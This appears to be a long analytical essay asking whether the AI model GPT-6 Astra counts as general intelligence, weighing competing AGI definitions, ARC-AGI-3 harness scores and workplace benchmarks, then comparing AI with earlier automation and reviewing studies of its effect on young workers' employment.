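The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Many definitions of general intelligence exist, but they set very different tests.

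OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang and Nvidia have used a much easier standard of top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid that rates systems on breadth and on performance compared with people. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. On this grid, the best chess programs are superhuman but narrow.

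In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, tried to make the comparison measurable. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27. GPT-5 scored 57 but got no points for storing long-term memories.

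Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the most demanding definition of general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. He has suggested testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | At what | Must it learn new skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
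| OpenAI's charter | People | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not stated |
| Nvidia | Top-tier test takers | Professional exams | No |
| DeepMind, "competent" level | Median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Yes, as part of memory |
| Hassabis | Anything the human brain can do | All cognitive abilities | Yes |
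| ARC Prize | People | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently | Yes, this is the definition |

AGI probably arrived several years ago by Nvidia's standard, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top 10% of test takers (other researchers disputed the ranking). Few individual people would meet Hassabis's standard. He would answer that Einstein had an ordinary human brain, so the test measures what a human brain can do, not what most people achieve.

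The charter's definition is the hardest to apply. "Economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying, which no language model does. Even if one counts only work done at a computer, applying the definition requires comparing the system with people doing the same work, and most benchmarks don't include that comparison.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 does make that comparison. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it.

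That software, called the harness, passes the model each new screen, relays its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The table shows some of the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

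| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra on its lowest setting beat Astra on its highest setting without it by 34 points. Memory evidently mattered far more than effort. (It is odd that low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.)

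OpenAI had worked out why about five weeks earlier, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models write out private reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. For example, a model might work out on its twelfth move that the blue button turns a bridge, which must point left before the player can cross. On the thirteenth move it can see that it pressed the blue button, but unless it left itself a note, it has to work out the reason again. OpenAI's engineers let the model keep its reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public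 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

ARC Prize answered at the time that a single setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. The right scores for comparing Astra with other models are 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. Many outlets compared 99.9 with 7.8 instead, including TNW, which admits doing so in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9 percent score seems fair for judging what a system can do, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next and nobody built the adapter's features for these games.

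But then the result is due to both the model and the harness. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Nvidia's harness may have been more specialised than OpenAI's, but anyone who takes 99.9 percent as a sign of AGI still has to explain why Opus 5's result isn't one too. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra did not.

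### What "better than the human baseline" means

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If ten people try a level, four give up, and the other six take 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 120 actions, the baseline is 50, and only three of the ten did that well. The baseline is therefore stricter than the typical tester's performance, and OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48 percent. ARC Prize's statement that "Humans can solve 100%" of the games presumably means that at least one person solved each game.

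With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which the computers Autor and colleagues described in 2003 could not do at all.

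ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's best run. It paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 attempts. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect and there is a definite way to win. An office job has neither property, and ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

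### Scores closer to paid work

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the near-perfect results, including 98 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems. The results table lower down includes weaker ones. On AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete multi-step business workflows across different applications, Astra scored 41.4 percent, the best result listed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 57.2 percent with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0.

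None of these figures shows how a person would have done, so 41.4 percent could be better or worse than an office worker's score. The figures show that Astra's gains were uneven. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, averages several benchmarks. On the version current at launch, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Artificial Analysis replaced that version the day after launch with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets, according to TNW.

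One of the firm's tests covers realistic tasks from 44 occupations, which makes it more relevant to the charter than mathematics or games. Astra did worse on it than Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and TNW puts the drop at about 80 Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess. On its usual scale, a model rated 80 points below another wins a share of head-to-head comparisons equal to

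$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{80/400}} \approx 0.39$$

Judges would therefore prefer Sol's work about three times out of five. Astra gained about as much on a separate test of longer knowledge work, so it may be better than Sol at long assignments and worse at short ones. This mixed result is hard to describe as a general advance over people at most work.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closest to the charter's wording. The researchers gave AI agents the instructions and files from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, product designs, animated videos and small games. On average, a project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. People then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted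 it.

The best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. That score is no guide to Astra's performance, because Astra came eleven months later and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in half a year. Many of the projects were also visual, and agents in 2025 were poor at checking how their own work looked. Still, the index's method suits the charter's question better than anything in OpenAI's launch table, which doesn't include the index.

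OpenAI also changed some of its published figures after the launch. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent on the day of publication and later back to 4.2. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. The changes are a reason to give more weight to scores measured by others, though they don't amount to a scandal.

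### The case that machines are already there

Seven months before Astra, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made the most careful argument for this view in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from how people judge one another's general intelligence. Nobody can observe it directly, so people infer it from what a person can do, and they don't withhold the label from someone who can't speak Chinese or has never made a scientific discovery.

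Erika Johnson, summarising the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes olympiad medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. Few people reach the highest level, revolutionary discovery, so requiring it of a machine would be unfair. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading language models already meet the lower two.

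Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes their point that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The conversations lasted five minutes, and GPT-4.5 had been told to play a particular character. Without that instruction, judges chose it 36 percent of the time.

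A larger difficulty is that inferring general ability from hard tests works for people because their abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can win a mathematics olympiad can nearly always add up a restaurant bill. Machines do not follow this pattern. GPT-3, for example, beat specialised systems at trivia but failed at five-digit sums. Strong results on hard tests are therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, and a model's ability to do ordinary tasks has to be shown separately.

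Brockman's best argument on this point, as Blick summarises it, is that one system now both solves hard scientific problems and does routine office work, through the same screens people use. OpenAI says Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the previous best figure was 240. Brockman told Stratechery that earlier models needed a purpose-built connector to each piece of office software, and that many programs had no way to attach one. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard needs no connector, which removes a kind of rebuilding that machines have required since Hollerith's operators rewired their tabulators. Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer this way, so it is still far from reliable.

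People who agree that AGI is here disagree about when it arrived. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, thinks it arrived with language models themselves, a view he also published with Peter Norvig in 2023. He separates generality from skill, as DeepMind's grid does, and thinks the early models were general but barely articulate. If he or Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence existed before September 2026 and Astra improved it.

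### Almost, with gaps

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, asked whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was AGI. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He excludes most whole jobs, since using a computer is only part of them. His answer was "almost", or what he calls jagged AGI.

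Mollick gave Fable varied and difficult assignments. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. When he asked it to start a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the service's first issue. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

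In its research paper, Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 percent when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But he had asked Fable to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, and it didn't. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added another analysis in response to each criticism from its reviewing agents and never cut anything.

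These are one professor's impressions, formed with early access to the model and without a blind comparison with human work, though they are still informative. The old failures, simple mistakes and invented facts, had mostly gone, but the model still lacked judgement about when something is dull, too long or finished. Fable fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out.

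Gaps in a system's abilities matter less when people can tell where they are. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the whole job correctly $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of the time. A more uneven system gets nine steps right 99 percent of the time and one step right 60 percent of the time. Its average is also about 95 percent, and it finishes the job correctly about 55 percent of the time. But if a person reliably does the weak step, the uneven system's success rate rises to about 91 percent. If a person reliably does one of the even system's steps, its success rate rises only to about 63 percent.

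A machine with uneven abilities can therefore be the better partner, provided someone knows which steps to use it for, but it is poorly suited to working alone. Mollick finds the remaining gaps harder to describe than the old ones, which makes it harder to assign that work to a person in advance.

Uneven ability alone doesn't rule out general intelligence in an AI system, since an accountant who can't draw is still generally intelligent. But the accountant usually knows she can't draw and turns down drawing work, while AI systems recognize and decline tasks they can't do less reliably.

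### Memory and learning

The most common reason for rejecting the claim is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it doesn't learn from its work as a new employee does. Hassabis has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as missing from current systems. GPT-5 also scored zero on learning after training in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

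Brockman told Stratechery that if a system learns a customer's needs and adapts to them, it doesn't matter whether it stores them in its weights or in notes to itself. Notes had worked far better than the field expected. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 supports his view. Astra invented its own shorthand for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and reused it from move to move.

Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They call such devices "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another and can create an impression of generality. The label doesn't settle much. A workaround that works in every case is another way of doing the task, so what matters is whether there are cases where it fails.

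Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge suggests an objection. A clerk can leave a note saying that a certain supplier invoices in the wrong currency, but can't use a note to teach a colleague to read that supplier's handwriting. The objection weakens if the system can store examples of the handwriting, or its own internal states, instead of a description. OpenAI's adapter already preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. Only testing can show whether that is enough for months of work on one job, and a game that lasts a few hours is too short a test.

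Other critics object to how the systems got their abilities. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who made AGI a field, told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than a person and would reason better. Astra falls far short of that standard because it was trained on a large part of the internet. It does very well on ARC Prize's measure because the measure counts only actions taken after a game begins. It isn't obvious which starting point is right, since people also come to a new game with years of experience, though far less than the internet contains.

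Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Even so, a machine that did everything an expert does, but faster, would meet the standard in OpenAI's charter for that expert's work.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has the more basic objection that systems that learn mainly from text lack a working model of the physical world and can't plan properly in it. He also rejects the term "general intelligence", arguing in December 2025 that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, so there is no general intelligence for machines to match. Hassabis, who also denies that current systems are AGI but thinks AGI is possible, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with a universal kind that could solve any problem.

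### Who moved the goalposts

Those who say AGI has arrived accuse the doubters of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. The online notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quote the *Nature* comment's objection to "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". Forrester makes the same complaint about Marcus, who helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with a different and harder list.

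The dates are fairly good evidence that Marcus did not invent new demands. He agreed that list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024, as part of a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that completing eight of the list's ten tasks would count as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

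Forrester is right that the list is hard, though. Three of the tasks call for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did all seven of the others would still fall one short, and nearly everyone alive would fall short too. This makes the list a poor test of whether a machine matches people, although it is a reasonable subject for a bet about progress.

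ARC Prize also kept to its earlier position. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its interest in exploring tests of open-ended innovation and self-improving AI next is harder to defend. Its games were appealing because ordinary people could solve them and machines couldn't. If ordinary people would also fail the next test, it will no longer measure the gap between people and machines.

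The companies have also changed their standards, but in ways that make AGI easier to claim. OpenAI had defined AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work. By September its president was telling the *Financial Times* that AGI was more of a mission concept, almost a spiritual one, according to Blick, and a claim in that form can't be proved wrong. Huang has declared AGI achieved on two different grounds in one year.

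The doubters' better reply is that benchmarks were always proxies for general intelligence. Chess turned out to be a bad proxy when programs without general intelligence beat grandmasters. People had thought that playing chess well required general intelligence because the two seemed to go together in humans. Changing a mistaken test is different from refusing to accept a result. But someone who can always call the last test a bad proxy has made no claim that evidence could refute, so the doubters also need to say in advance what would change their minds.

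AI systems are already getting close to some of the tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are relevant to one of them. AGI Society also reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. That is relevant to the task about proofs, though one proof falls far short of the arbitrary ones the bet requires. A different and more capable OpenAI model had produced the solution, and the combined abilities of a company's separate models don't amount to one general system. The bet runs until the end of 2027.

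## What the six cases share and where the latest differ

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as general intelligence depends on the definition used. It is easier to check whether today's systems differ in kind from earlier machines, because we have a historical record of the earlier ones. The table compares the six kinds of work. The programming row is the least settled because it covers only five years.

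| Work | Operation the machine took over | Reach without rebuilding | Measured gain | Time to spread | What people still did | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Arithmetic in fixed steps | Arithmetic only, then (from 1948) any procedure someone could write out | Cost fell fivefold by the 1930s and a further 700-billion-fold by 2006 | About 130 years, from the arithmometer to the end of human computing | Worked out and wrote the procedures | Occupation ended; some ran or checked the new machines |
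| Counting records | Counting and part of the sorting | Census cards only, until a wiring panel in 1906 | Tabulating 8 to 10 times as fast, whole job about twice | One census, with one customer | Read the returns and punched the cards | Temporary clerks punched instead of tallying |
| Telephone calls | Connecting local calls | That task only | 2.4 seconds a call, and far fewer operators | 76 years, from the 1902 trials to 1978 | Dialled, and handled long-distance and emergency calls | Older operators lost work or pay; young women mostly found other jobs |
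| Bank ledgers | Posting and sorting cheques | Any procedure someone could program, but the reader and sorter took only cheques | Posting 135 times as fast, handling costs down about 30 percent | 16 years at one bank | Read handwritten amounts, ruled on overdrafts | About 2,500 bookkeeping jobs went |
| Translation | Choosing words in another language | One language pair at first; many other tasks since 2020 | None in the 1960s; about 20 cents per thousand words by 2025, before checking | 52 years, from the 1954 demonstration to Google Translate | Corrected the output, translated high-stakes texts | An estimated 28,000 fewer American jobs |
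| Programming | Writing code | Most programming and much other computer work | About 30 percent more releases | About five years | Chose what to build, checked the result | Slower job growth, fewer young hires |

### What recurs

The gain on the whole job was always much smaller than the gain on the step the machine took over. Programming with AI agents follows the same pattern as Hollerith's tabulator and ERMA. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30 percent.

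These figures give a rough estimate of the mechanised step's share of the work. Tabulating took Hollerith's two rivals 36 and 24 percent of their time. The Bank of America's saving implies that posting and sorting made up about 30 percent of the cost of handling cheques, or more after allowing for the price of the computers. For programming, the earlier calculation from releases puts coding at about 26 percent of the work if coding is eight times as fast, or 36 percent using the smaller rise in coding activity that Demirer and colleagues measured. In three cases about seventy years apart, the machine took over between a quarter and a little more than a third of the work, though three cases prove little and these mix hours with dollars. The share matters because taking over a third of the work can raise output by half at most, while taking over nine tenths could raise it tenfold.

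People were left mostly with the work at the start and end of the job. Somebody had to put the material into a form the machine could take, by punching a card, dialling a number or typing the amount of a cheque, and somebody had to take responsibility for the result. Language models accept ordinary sentences and photographs of handwriting, so the work of preparing the input has shrunk more than in any earlier case, but the work of checking the result has not shrunk.

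Employers mostly reduced staff by hiring fewer people. Telephone companies did this, largely closing the occupation to young women, as did American employers of translators and probably the Bank of America, where turnover was high. The exceptions were the human computers, whose occupation ended outright, and the older telephone operators, who did worst.

How quickly these machines spread depended less on their sophistication than on what had to be in place first. Dial telephones spread slowly because they needed new equipment in every exchange. ERMA spread quickly because one bank owned all the branches. Coding agents spread faster still because they were delivered over a network to computers that programmers already had.

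The broader machines didn't consistently harm workers more, either. The dial switch could do only one thing, but it hurt telephone operators more clearly than the far more general computer hurt clerks. Broad machines may still be worse for workers, but the table doesn't show it, so that claim needs other support.

### The case for continuity

Narayanan and Kapoor made the general case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing methods, making products and adopting those products, which proceed at different speeds. In slides about the paper, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as the example. Language models came first, then code editors that used them, then people making simple apps for themselves. The last stage, software tailored to each person, is still to come.

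Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to take decades because people and institutions change slowly (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In a May 2025 post, they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, it hardly matters to the economy whether Astra is AGI.

Their 2026 essay on programmers explains why. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich in which people decide what to make, somebody executes it, and people deliver it. Delivery includes testing the work and being accountable for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, execution. They cite a 2019 paper by Microsoft researchers in which earlier estimates of the time developers spend coding ranged from 9 to 61 percent, which includes the quarter to a third worked out above.

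Narayanan and Kapoor also present evidence that companies blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. In March 2025 New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was involved. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and 2 percent because of AI they were using.

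This is good evidence against the headlines but weak evidence about displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that layoffs are the wrong signal, because the effect works through slower hiring. A company that replaced clerks the way telephone companies replaced young operators would never have to file a layoff notice. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a more telling study, in which Federal Reserve economists found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, the shortfall comes to nearly 9 percent. The study leaves out the self-employed, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

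They add that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. But this count leaves out occupations that automation greatly reduced without eliminating. Telephone operators, for example, still exist in small numbers, so the count doesn't reflect the jobs lost to the dial telephone.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a different argument for continuity in the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), comparing the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which loses most of the detail but lets strangers coordinate. They argue that a large model similarly compresses the written record. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and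 on the judgments of people who rated the model's answers.

The translation case fits this description well, since models learned from millions of sentences that human translators had already paired. AI can still be important under this comparison, because print and bureaucracy changed societies profoundly. The article lists clerks, typists and human computers among the workers whom earlier systems displaced. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

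I would separate two claims here, though.

The claim about where the models' knowledge comes from has held up, but the claim that they "simply sample and generate text" has held up poorly since March 2025. An agent can now run a shop's tests, read the error and revise its own repair, which no library catalogue or market price does. Astra also worked out the rules of games that came without instructions.

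### The case for a difference in kind

People had to rebuild, rewire or program every earlier machine for each new task, but GPT-3 needed only a description or a few examples. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, makes this the dividing line in the history of his own field, sociology. Statistical software took over computation, then web tools took over data collection, then machine learning took over text analysis, while researchers kept the reasoning. He argues that since about 2024, agents have automated the reasoning itself, from the literature review to the finished manuscript.

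Zhang proposes a framework but doesn't test it, and his example is a set of 26 research tools that he also used to prepare the paper. His claim that every earlier wave handed machines a rule-based task isn't quite right, because the text classifiers of the 2010s learned from examples, as LeCun's cheque reader had in the 1990s. Machines were learning from examples instead of following written rules some twenty years before they could move between tasks.

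Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, identify a different break between AI and earlier tools in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). Earlier tools mostly changed secondary parts of a profession, such as how people communicated results. The printing press, for example, spread ideas without changing who had them. AI can now produce the proof or the painting itself, so a correct proof no longer implies that anyone understood it. Klowden and Tao also call AI a natural evolution of human tools, which is compatible with this break because a tool can develop from earlier ones and still do what none of them did.

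Neither argument says much about jobs. For that, the more serious difference is that one system may also take over the work to which displaced people would have moved. When human computers, would-be telephone operators and bank tellers moved to other work, it was work the machine couldn't do. Suppose the new machine can do a share $q$ of any new tasks that appear. To re-employ 1,000 people, the economy then needs new work for

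$$\frac{1000}{1-q}$$

people. With $q$ near zero, as with the dial switch, 1,000 is enough. With $q$ at one half it takes 2,000, and at nine tenths it takes 10,000. Nobody has measured $q$ for current systems.

### Replies on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people still have to specify what they want. They borrow from Fred Brooks, who argued forty years ago that much of the difficulty of software lies in working out what it should do, and that no tool removes this difficulty. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to make the same one, so the valuable decisions become higher-level ones, and people move to those. People also stay accountable because laws and norms can require it. And demand for software, unlike demand for food, has no clear limit, so cheaper code should mean more work for engineers.

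The step most open to doubt is that people move up with the decisions, because it assumes they stay better than the machine at whatever comes next. One OpenAI researcher was not at all sure he would remain the better judge of ideas. Keeping people accountable also doesn't settle how many of them a firm needs, since one engineer can sign for the work that ten used to do. So far, releases haven't risen nearly as fast as code. If they began to, that would be a good reason to drop the sandwich model.

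In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essayist oliviahelens argues that even if a technology's effects arrive gradually at first, it may not be continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is correct, as the dial switch shows. It took decades to spread but ended the local operator's job in each city within minutes. But oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The remaining disagreement is largely about what AI will mean for people's idea of themselves, which employment figures can't settle.

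### How far AI has spread

Makrehchi proposes a more practical test. If labour markets, schools and law adapt to AI within years, that supports continuity, and if AI overwhelms them within months, that supports rupture. So far, the result depends on which evidence one counts.

Measured by the number of users, generative AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Surveys suggest that nearly half of American workers have adopted generative AI.

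Adoption has been slower among firms. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, and the share rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to about 10 percent. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, which includes, for example, a plumber using a chatbot to write advertisements. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share on the new question had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Most of the jump between the two series is due to the change in the question.

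Economists last measured generative AI use carefully in 2024. Narayanan cites their survey estimates that 40 percent of American adults used it but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Programmers alone have probably raised the share of hours since then.

Profits have changed least. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These figures come from managers' own reports, and firms that spend heavily on reorganising may see the benefit later, as they did with office computers.

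So access to AI has spread faster than anything else in the table, but its depth of use looks ordinary. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than their opponents'. But a free chatbot was bound to spread faster than copper wire, so neither number is much evidence of what kind of machine AI is.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026.

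They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would stand at 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

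By the same measure it was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

The loss came mainly from fewer hires rather than more departures, as it did with most of the earlier machines. Average base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. The economists also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, and found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand it whole tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. One explanation is that models replace what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates offer, but complement what they learn on the job.

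The economists adjusted for several of the other things that changed for young office workers in the same years. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations among workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
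| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education matters most, and the result is hard to interpret. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, the adjustment rightly removes that difference. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists were looking for. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems right.

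The end of the pandemic boom can't explain the whole fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. That employment rose 13 points relative to unexposed jobs by mid-2020 and had returned to its earlier level by late 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points further, whereas a simple return to normal would have stopped at the old level.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than average. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's national survey, where it could easily be zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, but different ones for education, health and public administration. The finding is most reliable for white-collar industries, and the 19 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't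 claim that AI caused the gap.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame working from home. A manager can train a beginner more easily in person than over video, so firms with remote staff may prefer people who need no training. The jobs that people can do from home are largely those exposed to AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

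Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Junior hiring had also begun to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

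Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, while the payroll records give workers' ages. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job, but they come from one company's clients in one country.

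The payroll study also finds the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, but the exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks. Phones and accounting software were already reducing the need for tellers and bookkeepers before 2022, so some of that gap may be a continuing effect of earlier automation.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, also distrusts the remote-work paper because, he told Fortune (2026), it has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker ones of AI use. The payroll study also measures AI use indirectly, inferring it from occupations because ADP hides the names of the firms. Employers tell Cappelli that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

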